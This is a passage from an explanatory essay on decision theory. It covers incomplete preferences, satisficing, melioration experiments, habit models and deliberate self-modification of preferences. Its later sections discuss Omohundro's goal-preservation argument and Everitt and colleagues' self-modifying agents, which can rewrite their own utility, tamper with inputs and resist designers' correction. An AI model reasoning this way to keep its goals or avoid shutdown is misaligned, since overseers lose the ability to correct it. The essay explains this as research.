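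They acknowledge some weaknesses in the argument. The members must agree about which offers are likely to come up, and the members ignore the future when voting on a trade but consider it when making a deal. For a single person, the equivalent of a deal would be deciding how to rank options that they cannot rank. This goes beyond planning, because it changes the preferences themselves.

Kay may have a way to avoid losses without completing her preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes that at each point a person should take the plans they now find acceptable and rule out any that they earlier considered worse than another of those plans. Kay may swap the seven-day holiday for the painting course. If someone then offers her the six-day holiday, she must refuse, because she could have had seven days. Petersen proves that people who follow this rule never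 accept a certain loss or pass up a certain gain, as long as their preferences contain no circles. The proofs cover naive and sophisticated choice, including many cases with uncertain outcomes. Some of them assume that preferences stay the same, so they would not apply if Kay fell in love with painting halfway through the course.

Gustafsson would object that only options still open to Kay should affect her decision, and the seven-day holiday is no longer available when she refuses the six-day one. But Petersen's rule is less demanding for Kay than resoluteness is for the potential addict, because it never requires her to act against a preference. It only settles choices that her preferences leave open. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds, at least as a guide to how advanced AI systems would behave, but does not try to settle the matter.

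Petersen developed the rule to defend a proposal for AI systems that would let people switch them off. The proposal depends on the systems' preferences remaining incomplete. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because once Kay has picked a plan, she acts as if she had ranked everything. Petersen replies with the case of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. By the same reasoning, an observer who saw Kay only after she had chosen a plan could explain everything she did with one fixed ranking, but would be wrong about what she prefers.

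## How limited reasoners choose again and again

The people in the last section could compare whole plans, but someone deciding where to have lunch for the two-hundredth time rarely does. They go back to the usual place, or stop at the first one that looks all right. Theories of bounded rationality describe procedures like these. Most of these procedures depend on what the person has already chosen or come across, so they can make choices path dependent whether or not the person's preferences change.

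### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon proposed a procedure in 1955 that he later named satisficing. A person sets an aspiration level, the lowest payoff they would find satisfactory, then examines the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level.

Suppose someone new to a town has an aspiration level of 4, and its two cafés are worth 5 and 7 to them. They will keep going to whichever café they try first and never try the other, so two newcomers with identical tastes could eat in different places for years. If one person came across the cafés in a different order on two separate stays, their choices would violate the weak axiom. Yet they would prefer the café worth 7 on both stays, and would pick it if they ever compared the two. The path dependence comes from how they search, not from a change in their preferences.

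Simon's example is the sale of a house, where offers arrive one by one and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. He worked out that the best price to hold out for on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting the best prices from then on. To calculate it, the seller would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon thought that a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers come in and adjust. Looking for a good option instead of the best one can take far less work. In two chess positions that he tried, about 10²⁴ sequences of sixteen moves were legal, but a player looking for a clearly good move needed to examine fewer than 100.

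He also suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Suppose that after each lunch the newcomer's aspiration level moves halfway towards what they have just received. If they start at 4 and try the café worth 5, their level rises to 4.5, then 4.75, and never passes 5, so they stay. If they start high enough, the order in which they try the cafés doesn't matter. For example, if they start at 8, the café worth 5 disappoints them and their level falls to 6.5. They then try the café worth 7, find it satisfactory and stay there. If they try the café worth 7 first, both cafés disappoint them, but by the third lunch the better one is acceptable and the other is not.

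In the basic model, the payoffs and the aspiration level are fixed and only the order of the options varies. So someone with an aspiration level of 4 who finds a café worth 5 and keeps looking is a counterexample. If aspirations can change, we need to know the rule by which they change, or ask people before they start looking what they would accept. Otherwise we could explain any stopping point by saying the person's standards had just dropped. Simon adds that persistent people may respond to failure by widening their search instead of lowering their standards.

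### Taking what pays better now

The cafés are worth the same however often the newcomer visits them. Simon noted that payoffs might instead depend on earlier choices. The best approach would then be to choose a strategy for the whole sequence at the outset, but this would soon become too complex for anyone to work out. As a compromise, he suggested judging each option by its immediate payoff and the position it leaves you in.

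People who meliorate choose whatever has the higher payoff at the moment and ignore how that choice affects later payoffs. *Melioration* (Herrnstein and Prelec, 1991) applies this idea to choices that people spread over a long period, such as how often to exercise, how much to save and how many lottery tickets to buy. The theory implies that such choices can be predictably worse, by the person's own preferences, than the alternatives.

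Suppose that x is the share of option A among a person's last ten choices, and that the options pay

A: 5 − 4x

B: 4 − 4x

A always pays 1 more than B, but choosing it lowers what both options will pay. Someone who always chooses A has x = 1 and gets 1 a round. Someone who always chooses B has x = 0 and gets 4. For any mixture, the average payoff is

x(5 − 4x) + (1 − x)(4 − 4x) = 4 − 3x

so the person does worse the more they choose A. Choosing A once instead of B brings in an extra 1 now, but costs 0.4 in each of the next ten rounds, a net loss of 3.

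A meliorator considers only the extra 1. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* explains that psychologists have written this process as an equation in which the share of A grows faster the more A's current reward exceeds B's. In this case the difference never shrinks, so the share grows until the person chooses only A.

If the difference does shrink, a meliorator stops partway. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, imagine someone who can have free caviar or free hamburgers at every meal. The person always enjoys hamburgers equally, but enjoys caviar less the more of it they have eaten lately. A meliorator will eat caviar until it is no better than a hamburger. Someone who took the effect into account would ration the caviar and enjoy it more each time. The researchers call the neglected effect an "internality", by analogy with an externality,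 which is an effect of one person's choices on somebody else.

We could write the diner's enjoyment as a fixed function v(a, h), but a meliorator applies it to one meal at a time, like the listener who judged concerts only by today's tastes. This resembles naive choice, except that a meliorator need not have made a plan.

### Experiments with money machines

Psychologists had found melioration in rats and pigeons, which typically lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. In the earliest experiment with people that Herrnstein and colleagues describe, from 1986, seventeen people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents per press. After each press they had to wait. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer as the share of key 1 in the last ten presses increased. People who always pressed key 1 would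 earn 67% as much as people who always pressed key 2. Nobody found the best strategy. All but one person pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% of them pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

In the 1993 experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues tested when people meliorate. Each time participants pressed a key, a "money machine" on a screen dropped a coin from one of two hoppers. For 24 people in one experiment, every coin was worth a cent but the coins took different times to fall, much as in 1986. For another 20, the coins fell at the same speed but differed in value. One hopper always paid 0.3 cents more than the other, and using it reduced what both would pay. In the second half of the session, people chose the hopper that was better at the moment almost 80% of the time when the coins differed in speed, but only about 30% of the time when they differed in value.

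People also did better when their choices had quicker effects. In an experiment with 64 participants, payoffs depended on either the last 6 choices or the last 20. On a scale where 1 means choosing the two hoppers in the best proportion, participants averaged 0.81 with the shorter history and 0.67 with the longer one.

Impatience seems to explain at most a small part of why people choose the faster coin. To test its role, the researchers had 64 people use the machine twice, once to earn coins and once to lose them from an initial sum. When every coin is a loss, choosing the one that falls fastest now means losing fewer coins overall, so impatience should help. People did come slightly closer to the best strategy when losing coins, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

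In the final experiment, three groups of twelve people received different instructions. People with no hint chose the faster-paying option 86% of the time in the last third of the session. A vague hint that repeated choices might affect the speed of both options reduced this to 73%. The third group was told exactly which option would speed up both and which would slow both down, but still chose the one that slowed both down 40% of the time. Only three of the twelve came close to the best strategy. Some who ignored the instructions said that they had not fully believed them, or that what they saw on the screen seemed to contradict them.

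Later experiments confirm that the form of the payoff matters. *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (2002) found that people chose well when payoffs differed in size but meliorated when they differed in probability, although practice without rewards could correct this. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization* (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2006), people kept choosing badly even with feedback about how they were doing overall.

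Melioration is therefore false as a universal law. It implies that nobody will keep passing over the option that pays more at the moment, but most people did so when the coins differed in value. Herrnstein and colleagues themselves call it clearly inadequate as a general theory, since people fast before dinner and avoid drugs for fear of addiction. They propose giving later effects a weight μ, which is 0 for a meliorator and 1 for somebody who takes full account of them. We could fit almost any behaviour by choosing μ afterwards, but experiments could have refuted the claim that μ falls when effects take longer to appear.

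### Whether meliorators are making a mistake

Participants in most of these experiments had to work out for themselves how the machine paid, and it may be unreasonable to expect them to succeed. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, had 12 students make 800 choices between two buttons, each of which paid either two cents or nothing. If n is how many of the last ten choices went to the better long-term button, the chances of a reward were

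better long-term button: (2/3) × (n/10)

other button: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n/10)

One button was always more likely to pay on the next press, but always choosing it would earn $5.33 on average, compared with $10.67 for always choosing the other. The students chose the higher-earning button 46.4% of the time and earned $7.72 on average. Seven clearly favoured the lower-earning button and three the higher-earning one.

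The researchers then calculated what an ideal learner would have believed after seeing the same choices and rewards as each student. The learner does not know at first how many past choices matter. It must discover that only the number of choices of each kind matters, not their order, which reduces the 1,024 possible histories of ten choices to eleven situations. It must then estimate the chance of a reward from each button in each situation. After 400 rounds, about half of the students had seen evidence that would have led this learner to rate the best strategy as the worst.

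These students could therefore have been maximising expected utility, with a fixed desire for money and a reasonable but false belief about how to get it. Similarly, Romeo wanted to live with Juliet but drank poison because he believed she was dead.

The argument has some gaps. Sims and colleagues ask what people should have concluded from the choices they made, but not whether those choices were a sensible way to explore. Someone who pressed one button fifty times in a row and then the other button fifty times would get about 30 rewards from the better button and about 20 from the worse one, whichever they pressed first. That would be a strong clue to which button was better, though they would have to suspect that long runs might matter. The ideal learner also starts by taking many strange rules seriously, and the researchers acknowledge that a learner with more suitable expectations would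 learn faster. Lack of information is also a less convincing excuse for the people whom Herrnstein and colleagues told how the machine worked, unless we count those people's distrust of the instructions.

### Keeping a running total

Instead of estimating what each option will pay, people might simply remember how well it has turned out. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1995), a person scores an act by adding up the results of the past occasions on which they chose it, and gives more weight to occasions that resemble the present one. With an aspiration level H, the score is

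U(a) = Σ s × (u − H)

where the sum runs over the past cases in which the person chose a, u is the utility of the result and s is how similar the case is to the present one, from 0 to 1. An act the person has never tried scores zero.

Suppose someone with an aspiration level of 4 is planning a holiday. They have been camping twice. One trip was much like the one they are planning (s = 1) and was worth 6 to them, and the other was less similar (s = 0.5) and was worth 2. Camping scores 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. This is more than zero, so they will go camping again before trying anything new.

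When the same problem keeps coming up, s is always 1 and the score is a running total. People can then keep choosing an option even when they know of a better one. If the newcomer with an aspiration level of 4 has been to the café worth 5 ten times, that café has a score of 10. One day it is closed, and they go to the café worth 7, which gets a score of 3. The next day they go back to the first café, even though they enjoyed the other one more. Gilboa and Schmeidler also have a version that uses averages, in which the newcomer would switch. We could test the version with totals by closing people's usual café for a day. If those who enjoyed the alternative more switched to it at once, they would not be using totals.

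The aspiration level also affects how often the newcomer visits each café. If the level is 8, each visit lowers the first café's score by 3 and the second's by 1, so they keep the scores about equal by visiting the second three times as often as the first. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, show what happens if the level then moves gradually towards the best average result so far. By the time it has fallen to 7.1, the shortfalls are 2.1 and 0.1, and the person visits the better café 21 times as often. As the level approaches 7, they choose the better café almost every time.

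The general result applies to any finite number of options with uncertain payoffs. If a person's aspirations start high enough and adjust in this way, they will almost certainly come to choose the best option nearly all the time. The starting level needed depends on the payoffs, which the person does not know, so it is safer to keep raising aspirations slightly above the best average, at longer and longer intervals but without ever stopping. This leads to the best option with probability 1, wherever the aspirations started. Without these increases, a person whose aspirations start low may keep a poor option forever. Aspirations that stay very high lead to almost random choices.

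In this model, the utilities of results and the judgements of similarity stay fixed, while memories and aspirations change. A person with no foresight and no idea of the probabilities can eventually behave like an expected-utility maximiser. But the proof requires the same problem to recur with the same payoffs, and the payoffs change if a person's choices change what they enjoy.

### When the total is the preference

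In *Cumulative Utility Consumer Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) interpret the running total differently. Past consumption directly changes what the consumer wants. It provides no information, because the consumer already knows how good each product is. Each time they consume product i, its desirability U(i) changes by a constant amount u(i), and they always choose the product with the highest total. This is a choice-dependent utility like Ana's.

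If all products start equal and the first one a person tries has a positive u, they will choose it forever, even if another has a larger u. If every u is negative, they get bored and keep switching. For example, if soup has a u of −1 and stew has a u of −3, in the long run the person will have soup three quarters of the time and stew one quarter.

Desirability changes after every meal, yet a fixed function predicts the long-run mixture. If f is the share of soup, the person ends up where

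−½ × [f² + 3(1 − f)²]

is as large as possible, which is at f = 3/4. An economist who looked only at the year's shopping could take this function for the consumer's utility and would predict the shares correctly. But the consumer never consults it. At each meal, they just choose what they are less tired of. For products with positive u, the corresponding function does not work as well, because the person may settle on a product that does not maximise it.

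With the values above and equal starting points, nobody would have stew twice in a row under the model, because one helping makes it less desirable than soup. Gilboa and Schmeidler call their theory "too easily refutable" because its predictions are so definite. Letting the values vary randomly solves this problem, but then every finite sequence of meals has some chance of occurring, and we can only say that some are improbable.

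### Getting stuck by habit

A person in the consumer model either never leaves a product or never settles on one. In real life, people tend to stay with a habit for a long time and then sometimes drop it. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *By Force of Habit*, model this by letting memories fade and allowing some randomness in choice. Their example is deciding where to have lunch. The utility of place i on day t is

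U(i, t) = U₀(i) × [1 + Σ φ(t − t′)]

where U₀(i) is what the place is worth apart from habit, and the sum runs over the earlier days t′ on which the person ate there. The function φ gives the lasting effect of a visit, which shrinks as time passes. Each day the person considers one alternative j and switches to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β × [U(i, t) − U(j, t)]))

This is the logit rule for two options, with β as the inverse of the noise τ. When β is large, the person rarely switches to something they like less.

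Whether a habit can become permanent depends on how quickly memories fade. Suppose there are very many places to eat, all with a U₀ of 1, and someone has eaten at the same one every day. If the effects of their visits can never add up to more than some finite amount, the place's advantage is limited, so there is always at least a small chance that they will switch, and eventually they will.

The person may take a long time to leave, though. If a visit t days ago adds 1/(1 + t)² to the utility of a place, the total effect of daily visits approaches about 1.64. With β = 5, the person will stay for roughly exp(5 × 1.64) days, or about ten years. Someone who observed them for five years could easily think they would never leave.

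If memories fade more slowly, so that the total grows without limit, the person may really be trapped. Moran and colleagues consider effects of the form

φ(t) = C / (1 + t)^γ

When γ is less than 1, the chance of leaving falls so quickly that the person has a positive probability of never leaving. When γ is exactly 1, the total grows like the logarithm of time, and the chance of leaving on day t is roughly 1/t^(βC). The person can then be trapped forever only if βC is greater than 1, because otherwise these chances add up to infinity. When γ is greater than 1, nobody is trapped permanently.

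The places in this calculation are equally good, so being trapped in one does not make a person worse off. But if another place had a U₀ of 2, an advantage that grew without limit would eventually outweigh that difference too. Simulations also show that people get trapped more easily when they can switch only to something similar to what they have, because they keep returning to the same few options.

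The intrinsic utilities, the rate of forgetting and the amount of noise stay fixed in this model, so we could rewrite it as a fixed function of the person's history. But unlike Becker and Murphy's rational addict, the person does not use that function to plan ahead.

Moran and colleagues support the model with mathematics and simulations, and refer only to anecdotal evidence about real habits. The model predicts that people become less likely to leave a place the longer they have been going there, but this would also happen if habit had no effect, because those who like a place most stay longest. A better test would be to assign people to cafés at random for a month and then let them choose. If they were no more likely to go back to their assigned café than to any other, the model would be wrong about them. A preference for the assigned café would not show whether the visits made people like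 it or only taught them what the food was like.

### Choices that disturb one another

In all of these models, choosing an option changes how much the person wants that option, or others like it. In *Measurable Systems and Behavioral Sciences*, Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky study how a choice from one set can change what a person will choose from a completely different set. They borrow their mathematics from quantum mechanics, where measuring one property of a particle can disturb another.

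The idea requires nothing mysterious, as the example of a fly in a box shows. Two removable partitions divide the box into four rooms. To find out whether the fly is on the left or the right, we must lift the partition between front and back, which lets the fly move between the front and back rooms. If it is on the left, we can repeat the test a hundred times and get the same answer. But if we then test whether it is at the front or the back, we must lift the other partition, and the fly may cross to the right. The next time we test left against right, we are equally likely to get either answer.

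Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's example with people uses two well-known games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Suppose someone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and does so again if they replay it immediately. In the Ultimatum Game, they then choose to offer 1 and keep 9 rather than offer 6 and keep 4. When they return to the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may defect. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky suggest that the person was torn between trust and the fear of being exploited, that cooperating settled this conflict for a while, and that making a selfish offer brought it back.

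A model of this kind has a set of possible states of mind and two fixed rules for each decision. The first rule gives the probability of each choice in a given state, and the second gives the state that follows each choice. Unlike F in the equation for choice-dependent utility, the first rule can leave a choice uncertain even if we know the person's state completely. Before someone plays a game, there may be no fact about whether they prefer to cooperate, in which case their choice creates a preference instead of revealing one they already had.

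Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky assume that a person who makes the same decision twice in a row will choose the same thing. For some decisions this is false, as Agranov and Ortoleva found when they repeated their questions about lotteries. The model needs an extra source of noise to cover those decisions. For decisions that people do repeat reliably, the test is whether people become less consistent when they make another decision in between. The pattern of cooperating, making an offer and then defecting is only an illustration. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky mention an unpublished experiment with the same two games in which the order of the games affected people's choices, but such an effect has simpler explanations. For example, making a selfish offer might make people feel more selfish, which an ordinary choice-dependent utility could represent.

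### The best use of limited thought

Many of the procedures above look like poor substitutes for maximising utility. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that such shortcuts are often the best that a limited mind can do. In resource-rational analysis, which they set out in 2020, a researcher works out what problem a person is trying to solve, lists the mental procedures they could use and what each would cost, and then looks for the one with the greatest

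expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of the time and thought

The researcher compares the answer with what people do and revises the assumptions about their abilities if it doesn't fit.

Satisficing is a good example. Suppose that an untried café is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7 over the newcomer's whole stay, that finding and trying it costs 1.5 in effort, and that they can always go back to the best one so far. If that one is worth y, somewhere between 3 and 7, another search gains 7 − y half the time and nothing otherwise. It is worthwhile only if

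½ × (7 − y) > 1.5

which means that y must be below 4. The newcomer should therefore stop at the first café worth 4 or more. If searching cost only 0.5, they should hold out for 6. An aspiration level of 4 can thus be the best policy for someone who would always prefer a café worth 7.

Choosing the best shortcut may be harder than solving the original problem. Simon objected that people generally do not know how much effort a search will take or what they will gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Leonard Savage on a related puzzle from 1967. Expected-utility theory implies that a person betting on a remote digit of π should calculate it, even if the prize is not worth the effort. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to a paradox. The usual reply is that evolution and experience can give people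 good shortcuts, so only the researcher has to calculate which shortcut is best.

The analysis needs a utility function to define "best", but that function can change over a lifetime. If someone's tastes change with age, a researcher can judge the shortcuts they use at twenty by their tastes at twenty, and those they use at sixty by their tastes at sixty. This is harder when the shortcut itself changes their tastes. Suppose a person values their usual café at 5 and another at 6, and going to the usual one saves mental effort worth 0.5. By these tastes, the habit is a bad shortcut, because it gives up 1 in value to save 0.5 in effort. But if going there every day eventually raises the value of the usual café to 7, then by the new tastes the habit leads to the better café and also saves effort.

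A fixed utility function over whole histories would give a single answer, because it would count the growing enjoyment as a benefit of the habit. But a researcher who used one would be assuming that a person who is trying to avoid thinking about lunch has a ranking of every possible sequence of lunches. The person would not have to calculate with this ranking, but the researcher would need some reason to believe that they had it.

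The main empirical risk is that we can make nearly any behaviour look optimal by supposing that the alternatives would take too much thought. To avoid this, researchers must measure the effort of thinking separately, or vary it and see how choices change. If the analysis is right, people should use cruder shortcuts when thinking gets harder. Sims and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Worthy, Otto and Maddox in which people who had to remember something else at the same time were more inclined to choose the option that paid more at that moment. Hints about the money machine made people choose better. Both results fit the analysis, but most people given the strongest hint still did not choose the best option consistently, even though the hint spared them nearly all the thinking.

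### Learned patterns instead of maximisation

All the models so far assign numbers to options, even if people do not always pick the highest. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to explain choice without such numbers. They suggest that people decide what to do roughly as a large language model continues a text, by completing a pattern from what they have learned and what is going on around them. It is as if people were answering "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

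The theory is mainly about social norms. People speak loudly outdoors but not in a cinema, usually without thinking about it or being able to state a rule. According to Leibo and colleagues, people follow explicit rules by keeping them in mind, like instructions in a language model's input. Other norms become part of long-term memory with experience and guide people automatically. Reasoning carefully about costs and benefits is itself a norm, which people follow in some settings because others there expect it.

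The process of completing patterns stays the same, while the person's situation, memories and what they have learned change. Preferences come from these, so the theorist does not have to specify them in advance and can allow for choices that change them. The person who joined a choir for the company might now think of themselves as a singer and do what singers do, because their earlier choices are part of the pattern they are continuing.

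Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour. They argue that their theory can explain everything that theories of rational choice explain, and that it is preferable because it is simpler. It does not require a utility function, but it relies on a network that has absorbed much of a culture, whereas an economist's model of coffee drinking may need only two or three numbers. It is therefore not obvious which explanation is simpler.

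Another risk is that the theory can explain any behaviour. If someone does something surprising, we can always say that they were completing a different pattern, just as we could always add another fact about the past to a history-based utility function. For example, most participants using the money machine quickly found the faster coin, although few people have any cultural knowledge about hoppers that slow down with use. We might take this as evidence that they were comparing payoffs, but we could also say that they were completing the pattern of a person in a paid experiment, who tries to earn money.

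To test the theory, researchers would have to train a model on what people say and do, stop adjusting it, and use it to predict choices in situations unlike those in the training data. If a utility function with a few fixed numbers predicted those choices better, this would count against the theory. Even if the trained model did better, people could still have utility functions in the decision theorist's sense. If a person's choices at a given time are consistent, some ranking fits them, whatever process produced them. The choir member could be completing a pattern every week and still clearly prefer rehearsals to evenings at home.

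## Changing one's own preferences on purpose

The choir member joined for the company and came to love the music by accident. Someone else who doesn't care much for music might join the same choir hoping to come to love it. Both people's preferences change through what they do, so the equation u(t+1) = F(u(t), a(t)) describes them both. But the second person chooses a(t) partly for its effect on u(t+1). This is self-modification, an agent's deliberate change of its own preferences or decision procedure.

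People modify themselves when they deliberately change what they want or how they decide. Odysseus would have done this if he had taken a drug that made the Sirens' song bore him. Instead he was tied to the mast, a form of precommitment that left his preferences alone, so he still wanted to go to them. Someone who trains themselves to keep to their plans also modifies themselves, because this changes how they decide, even if they want the same things as before. Tastes that drift with age don't count, because nobody chooses the change. Ana's fondness for cycling doesn't count either, because it was a side effect of filling two free evenings.

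### Preferences about preferences

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other doesn't care which desire he acts on. The unwilling addict has a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagined a doctor who, to understand his patients, wants to feel a craving for a drug but doesn't want to take it.

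Richard Jeffrey put the idea into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). His example is a smoker who would like to have the opposite preference about smoking:

smoking ≻ abstaining

preferring to abstain ≻ preferring to smoke

The two lines are consistent because they rank different things. In Savage's version of decision theory, people have basic preferences only between the outcomes of their acts. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) explain in *Preference Change* that Jeffrey's version ranks propositions, meaning anything that could be true or false. Statements about one's own preferences are propositions too, so they can be ranked with all the others.

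A single utility function can explain why the smoker smokes and also wants to lose his preference for smoking. Suppose he values abstaining without a craving at 5, smoking at 3, and abstaining with a craving at 1. While he has the craving, he can get only 3 or 1, so he smokes. A treatment that removed the craving would get him 5, so he would give up as much as 2 for it. His second-order preference comes from ordinary wishes for health and comfort. The unwilling addict's second-order preference may instead be fundamental, if he would want to be rid of his craving even if the drug were harmless and the craving painless.

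### Why an agent might refuse to change

The smoker's present preferences favour the treatment, but in many other cases an agent's present preferences give it a reason not to change them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would generally try to keep their goals, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they are still pursuing it later.

The usual example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He wants nobody to be killed, and he can see that he would kill if he took the pill. He might be delighted with the results afterwards, but he has to decide by the preferences he has now, so he refuses.

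To put this more generally, suppose an agent with utility function u could adopt another function, w. Let a\* be the best available course of action according to u, and b\* the best according to w. Then

u(a\*) ≥ u(b\*)

because nothing ranks above a\* according to u. If the agent keeps u it will do a\*, and if it adopts w it will do b\*, so by its present standard it can't gain from the change. It loses nothing only if b\* is as good as a\* according to u. Bill Hibbard proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that modify themselves only if they expect a strict improvement. He thought this restriction reasonable, since there is no point in going to the trouble of a change that makes nothing better.

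Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that dropping a goal is irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half finished. They argue that she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it.

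A critic replied in an online discussion that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. She wants the wall to be blue, she knows it won't be unless she presses the button, and she doesn't press it. This seems right if what she wants is a blue wall. By her present utility function, pressing the button leads to a better outcome, so an expected-utility maximiser would press it.

But people want some things only on condition that they keep wanting them. Someone who looks forward to eating cake tomorrow would not take a pill tonight to protect their appetite, because if they stop wanting cake, they will not mind going without it. A utility function can represent such conditional wishes, but a person with that function then has no reason to preserve them. Gandhi's wish that nobody be killed is not conditional in this way, since he thinks killing would still be wrong if he wanted to do it.

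### When changing pays

The inequality compares only what the agent would do with each utility function. If having w also brings a benefit of its own, worth R according to u, the agent should adopt w whenever

R > u(a\*) − u(b\*)

Kavka's billionaire offers a benefit of this kind. Suppose you value the million dollars at 1,000 and a day of illness at −10. If you could take a pill that made you want to drink the toxin, you should take it, because you would lose 10 and gain 1,000. By the same reasoning, someone who cared only about minimizing the number of deaths would take Gandhi's pill if it made them kill one person and the payment for taking it saved a hundred.

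The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of advanced AI, mentions that agents may have reason to change their goals when other agents respond to those goals. For example, if thieves could tell that a shopkeeper wanted revenge no matter what it took, they might never rob the shop. Steven Byrnes lists Nick Bostrom's exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals, from the book *Superintelligence*, in a discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, an essay on whether intelligent minds must come to have fixed utility functions. The exceptions include the reactions of others, preferences about one's own goals (such as a wish to be moved by compassion rather than comfort), and the storage or processing that complicated goals require.

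In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present utility function, as Gandhi does, but reaches a different conclusion.

### Acquiring a taste, a faith or a habit

People often try to acquire new preferences, and many of these attempts serve wishes they already have. A man whose wife loves opera may try to like it too, because he wants to enjoy their evenings together. He has to sit through a few dull performances, but this may be worthwhile given his present preferences.

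Exercise is harder to fit into the argument, which assumes that an agent who keeps u will do a\*. Someone who wants to run for their health may find reasons to stay in on cold mornings. Suppose that a week with regular runs is worth 10 to them and a week without is worth 4. If they run one week in three, they average 6. If they loved running for its own sake, they would run every week, sometimes when they should be resting an injury, and might average 9. They would do better by their present preferences if they had different ones, even though the new ones aim at running rather than health.

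In a similar example from the discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, an agent who cares only about one branch of mathematics might make faster progress by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because they would need less supervision. Limited reasoners may therefore have a good reason, which perfect maximisers would lack, to turn derived preferences into fundamental ones.

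In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it was prudent to bet that God exists, and he advised those who agreed but could not believe to behave like believers until belief came. They would start because they wanted a reward, and might end up loving God and caring little about rewards. They could approve of this change based on their original preferences, as the runner does. But they would also be changing a belief without new evidence, and a false belief can lead people to make bad choices whatever their preferences, as Romeo's did.

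The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that some people try to change for reasons other than satisfying wishes they already have. Her main example is a student who takes a class in order to come to value classical music. If the student only wanted a good mark or cultured friends, her present preferences would explain why she enrolled, but she would not be aspiring to love music. If she already loved it in the way she hopes to, she would have nothing to aspire to. On Callard's account, the student partly grasps why music is worth loving and expects to understand it better later. When a quartet bores her, she takes this as a defect in herself rather than in the quartet, treating the listener she hopes to become as the better judge.

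Gandhi does not defer at all to the judgment of the killer he would become, so the two cases do seem different. A decision theorist could reply that the student already has a second-order preference for loving music, or for appreciating whatever is worth appreciating, and that her present utility function therefore favours the class. The theorist could always find some such preference to fit her choice. But she could not say much about what this preference is for, and she expects the class to correct what she can say. We can say she has a fixed wish to love good music, but most of what she learns will be about what that wish requires.

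(She may also be unable to know what loving music will be like until she does, a difficulty that philosophers discuss under the name of transformative experience.)

### Which maximisers keep their utility functions

The inequality u(a\*) ≥ u(b\*) covers a single change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied artificial agents that can change themselves at every step. At each time t, the agent picks an ordinary act and also the utility function it will have at t + 1. In another version it picks its next policy, a rule that gives an act for every possible history. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so the most it can get is

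1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Whether such an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues define three types:

| Agent | Judges later outcomes by | Expects its later acts to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | Adopts a utility function that gives everything the top score |
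| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy, whatever it changes | Does not care whether it modifies itself, and may do so harmfully |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic program sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, and then has no more reason to win at chess. It would do this even if it correctly predicted how it would act afterwards. A realistic program predicts that it would then play badly, which counts as a loss by its present utility function, so it does not use the bug.

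According to the theorem about realistic agents, if an agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by that function. In the proof, an optimal policy today cannot choose a worse policy for tomorrow, because doing so would lower the value of today's choice. Tomorrow's policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each day after that. Hibbard had shown that one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, and Everitt and colleagues show that all optimal policies are safe, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

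The result assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each will do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities are "modification-independent", which means that a modification brings no reward, penalty or other effect except through the agent's later actions. This excludes Kavka's billionaire and the smoker, who minds having the craving itself. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the board it reads.

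Keeping a utility function is also not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent whose designers intended its utility function to change as it learned would want to turn itself into one that had stopped learning.

### Imperfect maximisers

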